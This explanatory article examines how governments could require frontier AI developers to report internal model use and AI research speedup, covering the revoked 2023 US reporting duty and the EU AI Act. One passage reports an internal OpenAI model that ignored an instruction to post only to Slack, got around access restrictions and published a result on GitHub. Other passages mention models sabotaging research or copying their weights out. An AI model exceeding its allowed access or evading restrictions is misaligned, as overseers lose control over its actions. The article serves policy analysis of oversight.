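# Reporting internal AI use and AI research speedup to governments

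## Internal AI use and why governments ask about it

Internal AI use, or internal deployment, is a company's use of an AI model it built. The term matters mostly for frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest capability and cost of the day. Their staff use new models to write code, run experiments, test other models and generate training data, usually weeks or months before any customer can use them. Some models never reach the general public. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have adopted rules that require developers to give a public authority some information about their most capable models. Researchers, members of Congress and developers have proposed more. The rules and proposals differ considerably in what a company would have to report.

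### From training run to release

A developer trains a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training turns the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. Running the finished model is called inference, which also uses compute. A developer can get better results from an unchanged model by letting it work longer on each task or by running many copies at once, which is called inference scaling. The developer can switch the same machines between serving customers and doing its own research.

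A developer's own staff start using a model between training and release. This period is unusually well documented for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model (the safety document a developer publishes about a new model), early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company then held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before opening it to widespread internal use, the first time it had done so for any model. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, puts the interval at "at least six weeks". Even then, Anthropic set no date for wider release and gave access only to a limited set of partners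 that maintain important software, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers on its own.

Other models have been used internally for longer or shorter periods before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could cite only the three weeks that METR, an outside evaluator, had with the model before release, and they note that OpenAI's own testing may have begun earlier. They think the internal period has shortened over time, but three intervals, all from what companies chose to publish, are weak evidence of a trend, and Mythos Preview does not fit it well.

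Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts a system as internally deployed when it is available only within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models on public sale that the developer also uses for "privileged tasks": AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. It counts any model used for such tasks inside the company. The wider definition suits a government better because someone who looked only at the public product would miss how the model differs inside the company. A model that refuses harmful requests on a public website may run internally in a "helpful-only" version, which complies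 with any request, and may have permission to change code and launch training runs.

### Four things a government might be told

A report on internal AI use could contain any of four things, which are often confused in public discussion. Each can be illustrated with the example of a bakery that buys a machine.

| What a company could report | Meaning | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Internal capability level | How difficult a task the best model inside the company can do | The most difficult loaf the machine can make |
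| Share of research work done by AI | The part of the company's AI research and engineering that AI systems carry out, with or without human review | The part of the handwork that the machine does |
| Research speedup | How many times faster the company's AI progress goes because of AI than it would without it | How many times faster the bakery turns out bread |
| List of systems running internally | Which models run, on what tasks, with access to what | An inventory of the machines, and of which rooms each can enter |

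Suppose a loaf of bread takes five hours to make, two for mixing and shaping and three for rising and baking. If a machine does all the mixing and shaping instantly, its share of the handwork is 100%, but the loaf still takes three hours, a speedup of about 1.7 times. A better mixing machine would not shorten this further, because only rising and baking remain.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. AI systems have advanced quickly at writing code, but other steps can still limit the pace of research. Large experiments need scarce computing power, and a person or an AI system has to decide which ones to run. The paper cites Google's report that AI generates half of its new code, but that figure covers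 only one kind of task, so it doesn't show how much AI speeds up research overall.

Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview show how much a gain in staff productivity can differ from the resulting speedup in research progress. The company asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about four times. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold productivity gain would less than double its overall rate of progress, because promising ideas need compute for testing at scale and extra research effort brings diminishing returns. It estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly ten times further to double the rate of progress. These figures allow a rough calculation of the current speedup. If progress grows as productivity raised to some fixed power *e*, then 40^*e* = 2 gives *e* ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19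 is about 1.3. On that simple assumption, and with such rounded inputs, the self-reported fourfold productivity gain would make the company's progress about 30% faster.

Strong results on research tasks don't establish that a model can replace researchers. Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's bar for 40 hours of expert work on several automated research tasks. Yet only one of 18 employees in an internal survey thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and the company concluded that it was not close to replacing its research staff. Anthropic says this conclusion rests mainly on a qualitative judgment by one of its officers, which is hard for outsiders to examine.

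A government also cannot work out the speedup by watching how fast models improve. Anthropic measured how fast its own models were improving on an index combining many tests, and found that the rate had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it split the trend. It attributed the rise to advances by human researchers, based on interviews with the people involved, and gave outside reviewers more detail than it could publish. That explanation may well be right. But the speedup compares a company's rate of progress with what it would have been without AI, and only people who know how the work was done can estimate that.

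The list of running systems can change while the other three stay the same. For example, a developer might give an old model access to the code that trains its successors. The developer's best model would be no better and research would go no faster, but an error by the old model could now do much more damage. Governments cannot learn any of the four from training compute, which several laws use to decide which models they cover.

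### Why sales, releases and statistics come too late

When a company releases a model, news of it gets out whether or not the company reports anything. Kwon and Casper list the channels as market entry, user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage, and scrutiny by competitors. Internal use triggers none of these. It does not appear in sales, and any research it speeds up earns money only once the next model is on the market. Public releases come weeks or months afterwards, if they come. Economic statistics record sales, wages and investment, and internal use would enter them mainly as part of a developer's spending on chips and electricity, which also covers training and serving customers. Delaney and colleagues give a reason to expect the public signals to weaken, which is that developers may hesitate to sell the models that help most with AI research because competitors could use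 them too. That is a forecast about incentives, but if it is right, the gap between public and internal models will widen as internal models become most useful for AI research.

Kwon and Casper contrast AI with older industries. Nuclear plants in the United States have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit trial plans to the regulator before they test a medicine on people. With AI, most duties begin when a company releases its product.

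### Managing risk now

One reason for reporting is that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an unreleased model in limited internal use that OpenAI had designed to work on its own for very long periods. In an internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and got around restrictions that should have blocked its access to the outside. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several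 later records built on it.

The incident did little damage beyond making a useful training method public early. It is instructive because OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour, and because the model was doing AI research at the time. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI sees the episode as an argument for internal use, since a small, closely watched trial exposed problems before a wider release could spread them. That is a fair point, and a reporting duty heavy enough to discourage such trials would do harm. But the argument depends on the company watching closely and pausing when it should, and outsiders learned from OpenAI itself that it had done so.

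Delaney and colleagues distinguish dangers caused by a model acting harmfully on its own initiative from those caused by an employee or contractor who misuses or steals it. Either could sabotage research, use the model's capabilities in an attack, or copy the weights out of the company, where the developer's safeguards would no longer apply. Staff have voiced similar worries. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...* (2026) relays an Axios report of November 2026, based on more than two dozen anonymous sources, that both companies were struggling to control systems more powerful than those they offered the public. An Anthropic spokesperson, however, told Axios on the record that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

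### Learning whether AI speeds up AI

The other reason is the longer-term possibility that AI systems will improve the methods for building AI, producing better systems that may improve those methods again. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues describe how it could happen. As long as compute is available, many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people. They also note that compute may remain the bottleneck, that new tools fit awkwardly into existing work, and that the evidence for strong versions of the loop is limited. They expect at least some speedup but leave open whether it would be good on balance. It would bring benefits sooner, but safety research might lag because its progress is harder to measure, and public institutions already need years to respond to a new technology.

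Data on internal AI use would be useful even to a government that doubts there is a feedback loop in AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not brought a dramatic acceleration, but it held this view with less confidence than for any earlier model. Regular figures from several companies would help to show whether such judgments keep holding, and reports showing no speedup would also be useful. Delaney and colleagues call reporting on the extent of automation a "leading indicator" of faster progress, because it changes before the capable models are released publicly. There is a case for keeping some of this reporting confidential, since, as Charnock and colleagues point out, news that a developer had shifted much of its compute to internal research could push its competitors to do the same.

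Managing risk and detecting a speedup require different reports, so a law can serve one purpose well and not serve the other at all. To manage risk, an official needs to know which AI systems are running this month, what they can access and who is monitoring them. That information can be out of date within weeks. Detecting a speedup requires every developer to report the same measurements, taken the same way, over years, so a single filing is of little use.

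### Who would receive the reports

Four public bodies recur in the laws and proposals.

- The EU AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
- California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives developers' summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests frontier models for the US government, mostly by voluntary agreement. Since President Trump told agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", an order that ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes, news reports have called it CAISSI. Its independence is in question: according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.
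- The US Commerce Department, of which CAISI is a part, was to receive the reports under the first American duty of this kind, which President Biden ordered in 2023.

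## The 2023 US reporting duty for large training runs and its 2025 revocation

The first US duty to report large training runs lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden created it on 30 October 2023 by signing Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. An executive order is an instruction from the President to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where Congress has given the President that power. For the reporting duty in section 4.2, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950.

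### The legal basis

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the government could direct industry towards military needs. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a Mercatus Center policy brief, describes the Act's three main parts. Title I allows the President to put certain contracts ahead of a company's other orders. Title III provides loans and subsidies for expanding production. Title VII contains other powers, including one to demand information. Biden used only the information power, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI. Companies had to report on their work, but they did not have to build, sell or change anything.

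The Act lets the President use regulations, subpoenas or other means to get whatever reports are necessary or appropriate for administering it, including for studies of how well American industry can support the national defence. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress widened the Act's definition of national defence to include the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 4.2 closely followed this wording in its stated aim, which was to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI would be continuously available, including for the national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure.

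The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that surveys defence industries, made the argument in more detail when it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). BIS said that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that larger models could improve those products. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building such models, in case it had to encourage more to do so. It needed test results because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military use, and security details because an enemy could disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. It also had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

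In most of this argument, AI is something the armed forces may want to buy. Questions about what a company makes, how well it works and how securely the company guards it fit a law about supply more naturally than questions about how the company's own staff use the product. That may be part of why the duty did not cover internal use.

### Which models and machines counted

The duty applied to any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of weights and worked across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating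 powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if the version offered to users had safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests.

A definition like that would be hard to apply to a model that a company had not yet trained. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions, and his order included numerical thresholds that would apply until it did. BIS proposed slightly different thresholds in 2024.

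| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Proposed rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Machines in one data centre, with links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | Links of over 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, with no requirement that the machines share a data centre |

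The cluster trigger covered machines that could train a reportable model within weeks. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, but several weeks is more realistic because real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical rate. The trigger for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a model that specialises in DNA or proteins can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

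### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 required companies to report on four matters, on an ongoing basis:

- **Training.** Companies had to report any current or planned activity to train, develop or produce a covered model, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights.** They had to report who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them.
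- **Red-team results.** Red-teaming is a structured attempt to find flaws in a system, often by attacking it as an adversary would. Companies had to report the results and what they had done to make the model safer.
- **Computing clusters.** Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run to see whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to get biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, could be used to influence real or virtual events, or could copy or spread itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that ran none had little to report. Companies did not need permission to train or release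 a model.

### The proposal on cloud customers

Section 4.2 dealt separately with foreign customers who train large models on rented machines. It rested on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015. In the White House's *House Document 118-75*, Biden told Congress that this activity remained an unusual and extraordinary threat.

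President Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Under the interim trigger, the model's training had to both use more than 10^26 operations and run on a cluster that met the order's conditions. A report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass the same information to the cloud company, and another proposed rule would require them to verify their customers' identities.

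Commerce had published a draft proposal by the end of January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Under it, the government would learn of a training run from the owner of the machines, who has less reason than the developer to hide it. But the minimum information required did not include what the customer did with the finished model.

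### What the government collected in 2024

Biden gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to begin requiring reports. On 26 January, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop covered models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the plan at a Stanford event, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* presented the survey as a way to avoid another surprise like ChatGPT, because officials would learn about some of the most sensitive projects at companies such as OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

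By October 2024, the companies surveyed had told the Department of Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). Commerce published the same account. Neither account named the companies or gave details of their answers, and the Defense Production Act generally forbids the government from publishing such information. The only public evidence about the survey therefore comes from the administration that ran it. It shows that the government obtained information about models that companies had not yet trained, but not how complete or useful the answers were.

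### The proposed quarterly rule

On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed to replace the single survey with quarterly reports. A company would email BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October if it had carried out a training run or set up a cluster above the triggers, or planned to do so within the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to requests for clarification. A company that dropped below the triggers would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop filing.

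The questions would cover training, weights and red-team results, as the order required. BIS added a fourth topic, any other information about the models' safety and reliability or about activities that raised national security concerns. It also proposed that its questions need not be limited to these topics.

BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The threshold for models was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all" models then in use. BIS estimated that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

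The public had until 11 October to comment on the proposed rule. The White House still described it as a proposal at the end of that month, and Commerce does not appear to have finalized it before Trump revoked the order it implemented. The 2024 survey therefore seems to have been the only data collection under section 4.2, and the quarterly system never started.

### The objections and the replies

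One complaint was about cost. Mehra argued that detailed disclosures might require new compliance systems and specialised staff, delay products and put American companies at a disadvantage, though she noted that dollar figures were not readily available. BIS had already estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours and had offered to accept a short notice for quarters in which nothing had changed. Across 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. BIS had reason to underestimate the burden of its own rule, and it had not yet written the detailed questions. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would need only about two full-time staff. The argument about delay is weaker still, since a company could carry on training and release its model while BIS read the answers.

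A more serious drawback is the risk of a leak, because a government file showing where each leading company keeps its weights and how it guards them would be valuable to a thief. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but the only channel it had proposed for the quarterly notices was email.

Critics also disputed whether the Defense Production Act allowed the duty. Mehra accepted that the Act's wording on collecting information is broad, but stressed that the President may use this power only to carry out the Act, whose purpose is to secure goods and services for national defence. Earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible shortages, such as ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, and AI was not in short supply. She thought the information was more useful for designing future regulation than for producing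 anything. She also thought courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for a decision of great economic or political significance. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* warned that companies might invest less in the United States if presidents could apply the Act to any industry they chose.

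Part of Mehra's case rests on a questionable reading of the order. She argued that the reporting requirements served aims such as labelling AI-generated content and reducing discrimination. Those aims come from the order's opening sections on general principles, whereas section 4.2 has its own purpose, concerning defence and infrastructure. BIS had also supplied much of the link to military needs that she found missing. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's CSET, took a wider view of the Act and concluded that its application to AI "can be substantial". Mehra herself thought that courts would probably accept an order requiring AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries.

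The harder legal question is whether a permanent reporting duty still counts as an industry study. BIS has long used the same power to survey industries that matter to defence, so the January 2024 survey was fairly ordinary. Quarterly reports with no end date look more like regulation. BIS reasonably described them as an "ongoing assessment" of the industry, but that description would have been open to challenge. No court appears to have ruled on the question before the revocation.

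Biden's use of the Act made it easier for later officials to apply it to AI. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act, the Institute for Law & AI thought he probably meant Title I, which allows far stronger demands. It argued that Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the Act does not cover AI, although any particular demand could still be unlawful. This gives some support to the worry that one use of the Act would lead to others.

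The computing thresholds that triggered the duty also drew criticism. Omaar (2024) objected to their use in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The administration answered that the numbers were provisional, since the order told Commerce to update them regularly and BIS invited comments on them. But BIS kept the 10^26 figure in its proposal almost a year after the order, and changed only the conditions for clusters.

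### The revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The reasons he gave there concerned diversity programmes, immigration, and climate policy, not AI. Three days later he gave a reason specific to AI in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which described the revoked policies as barriers to American innovation and set a goal of global AI dominance. The order did not mention the reporting duty or give an example of a company that the duty had slowed down.

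In December 2025, Trump went further in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order that described Biden's policy as an attempt to paralyse the industry. He was criticising the policy as a whole, and Biden's order had led to more than a hundred federal actions besides the reporting duty, on subjects from housing to education. His description is hard to reconcile with the reporting duty alone, which BIS expected to take 15 companies or fewer a total of 5,000 hours a year.

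The revocation ended the instruction for the Commerce Department to require reports. Executive Order 14179 directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

The revocation left the underlying legal powers in place. The power to collect information comes from the Defense Production Act, and Trump's list did not include the 2012 order that delegates this power from the President to Commerce. In principle, BIS could have sent AI companies another survey without a new law. The power lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act, which it had most recently extended through September 2026. The legal basis for the cloud proposal also remained, since a March 2025 White House letter to Congress confirmed that the cyber emergency was still in effect.

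Voluntary testing did not depend on the reporting duty. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their new models before release, as Gizmodo reported in *The Biden Administration Touts Its Big Year in AI*. The institute has since become CAISI, and its testing is still voluntary. A 2026 executive order also relies on voluntary oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Voluntary testing differs from the revoked duty because companies can decline it and because agreements to test models before release fit poorly with models meant only for internal use.

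### What the duty would have revealed about internal use

Unlike most AI rules, the reporting duty in section 4.2 applied whether or not a company released its model. A company that trained a covered model and used it only internally would have had to report its training plans, who held the weights and the results of its red-team tests. Because nearly every model in use in 2024 was below the threshold, most early reports about models above it would have concerned models the public could not yet use.

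It covered much less of what companies do with their models. The table compares its contents with the four things a government might want to know.

| What a company could report | What section 4.2 required |
|---|---|
| Internal capability level | Test results on biological weapons, hacking, influence and self-replication, but nothing on skill at AI research |
| Share of research work done by AI | Nothing |
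| Research speedup | Nothing |
| List of systems running internally | Which covered models existed and who held their weights, but not their tasks, their access to other systems or who monitored them |

Commerce might still have been able to ask companies how much research AI was doing. Section 4.2 covered "any ongoing or planned activities" related to developing a covered model, and a company that uses AI to write the code for its next model is arguably engaged in such an activity. BIS's additional topic, on safety and national security concerns, would have given it a clearer basis for asking. BIS could have put the question in a quarterly letter and expected an answer within 30 days. But companies had no duty to volunteer the information, and BIS did not mention automated research in its explanation of the proposed rule.

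The timetable would also have suited long-term tracking better than managing immediate risks. If the rule had been in force in 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview had exceeded the threshold, BIS would probably have known about the training run since 2025. But the first filing date after Anthropic's staff began using the model would have been 15 April, eight days after the company announced it, and answers to BIS's questions would not have been due until mid-May.

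## The European Union's duty to notify very large models

The European Union's AI Act contains the closest equivalent still in force to the American duty that President Trump revoked. Since 2 August 2025, a company developing a very large model for the EU market has had to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of learning that the model will cross a compute threshold. The threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's order. But the Act is modeled on EU product safety law, whose duties mostly begin when a company puts something on sale, so it is unclear whether the Act's duties apply to a model that only its developer uses.

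### Which models count

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained network, while a system combines one or more models with other software, such as a chat window or a connection to a company's files. The duty to notify concerns general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech meets both conditions, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose because it can do only one narrow job.

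Companies have to notify the European Commission only about general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Commission uses this term for risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from models with an equivalent impact. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Commission's *General FAQ* explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also put a model below this threshold in the class if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

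The Commission must update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, but it was still 10^25 in the legal text of 27 July 2026. The guidelines describe training compute as an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, chosen partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

### How to count the compute

The 10^25 figure is cumulative. Under recital 111, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, it includes all computation meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. The recital's examples are the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that another AI model produces. If a developer has an internal model write training data for its successor, the computation for that internal use therefore counts toward the successor's total. The recital's examples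 do not include the computation an AI system uses to write the successor's training code or plan experiments.

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate the total. One is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their theoretical top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running for 90 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold.

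The other method starts from the model's architecture. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^25. A model with one billion weights trained on the same data needs about 10^23, which the Commission regards as typical for a model of that size.

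Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely have to count the compute they use, because the Commission says they take on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Act defines a provider as the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

### The notification and the label

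According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or "it becomes known that it will". The second condition can make the duty apply during training, or even before it starts. The reason, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, is that training a large model takes considerable planning and companies allocate the compute in advance. For example, a company that has reserved 10,000 chips for three months already has most of the numbers it needs for the hardware calculation.

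The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, usually an estimate of its compute. Article 52 does not require the provider to describe who will use the model or for what.

A provider can argue in its notification that, exceptionally, its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size, for instance because it lacks high-impact capabilities. If the Commission accepts this argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider would be unwise to delay its safety work while it waits for an answer.

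The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training compute, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Autonomy and access to tools are relevant to a model that does research inside a company, and the Commission could in principle designate a small but very capable model. But it has to know about a model before it can designate it, and it is unlikely to know about one that a company uses only internally. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has new reasons.

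The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would not show how the developers use these models.

### What the provider must then do

Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and the machines they run on against theft and attack.

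If a company sells a model in the EU, these duties also cover the months of internal use before release. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* quotes the duty on risk, which covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that providers should take appropriate measures throughout the model's entire lifecycle. If the model stole credentials or sabotaged an experiment while in internal use, the provider might have to report a serious incident.

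Article 55 does not require the provider to report how much research the model does or how much it speeds up research. The provider must keep technical documentation, but the AI Office sees it only on request.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into specific measures. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but under Article 55 a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

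Signatories agree to give the AI Office a model report. Under Measure 7.1, the most relevant requirement, the report must describe how the provider has used the model and expects to use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. If a developer's staff use a model to write code for its successor, monitor other models or grade their answers, the report should mention it.

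Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points to other parts of the chapter that concern internal use. Measure 7.1 also calls for a description of the versions of the model on sale or in use, including differences in their safeguards. This would seem to cover a helpful-only version that staff use inside the company. Under Measure 7.3, signatories must describe in general terms how they intend to develop the model further over the next six months, including through the use of other AI systems. The chapter also lists the capability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories have to consider it when they assess a model.

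No other rule in force in the EU or at federal level in the United States comes as close to requiring a report on automated research. But Charnock and colleagues object that the Code does not specify what information about internal use a company should disclose. A signatory could arguably satisfy Measure 7.1 with a paragraph saying that its engineers use the model for coding and evaluation, without giving the share of research that the model carries out, an estimate of the speedup, or a list of the systems the model can enter. Companies with very different levels of automation could therefore submit nearly identical descriptions.

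Timing is a further weakness. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code requires a detailed model report when a provider places a model on the market. Before that, the main document about an internal model is the company's general safety and security framework, which describes how it handles risk across its models. Providers must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide what counts as material. An internal model can change often, through further training or new connections to other software, without a release that would prompt another review.

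If Anthropic had filed a model report when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the AI Office could have read about the six weeks of internal use that had already taken place. The report would have helped officials understand the release, but it would have come too late to help them manage the risks of those six weeks.

### Whether the Act covers a model that is never sold

These duties are written for models that are on the EU market or on their way there. They are harder to apply to a model that a company trains for its own use and never sells. California's frontier AI law explicitly mentions internal use, but the AI Act does not.

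The dispute is about two phrases in Article 2, which sets the Act's scope. The Act covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them "into service", but for general-purpose models Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", so the Act could well cover an AI tool that a company builds for its European staff. Placing on the market means making something available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A model that never leaves the company does not easily fit that definition.

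A narrow reading of the EU AI Act leaves internal models out. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, supports this reading. It notes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, and that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach that market.

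Recital 97 is the main text on the question, and it supports both sides.

| What recital 97 provides | Effect on a purely internal model |
|---|---|
| Duties begin when a provider places the model on the market, and do not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before that | Outside the Act |
| If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market | Inside the Act |
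| Duties do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights | Outside the Act |
| This exception does not extend to models with systemic risk, according to the Commission | Inside the Act, if the model is large enough |

The European Commission gives its reading of the exception in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers. This reading matters here because almost any model that a frontier developer would want to use for research would take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

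Pistillo's main argument for covering internal models builds on the second row of the table. A model is of little use for AI research without tools, permissions, and access to code and computers, and a developer provides these by building the model into a system. When staff start using that system, the company has put it into service for its own use. Under the recital, the model inside it then counts as placed on the market, with all the duties that follow. The only internal models not covered would be those the company had not built into any working system, and there would be few of those.

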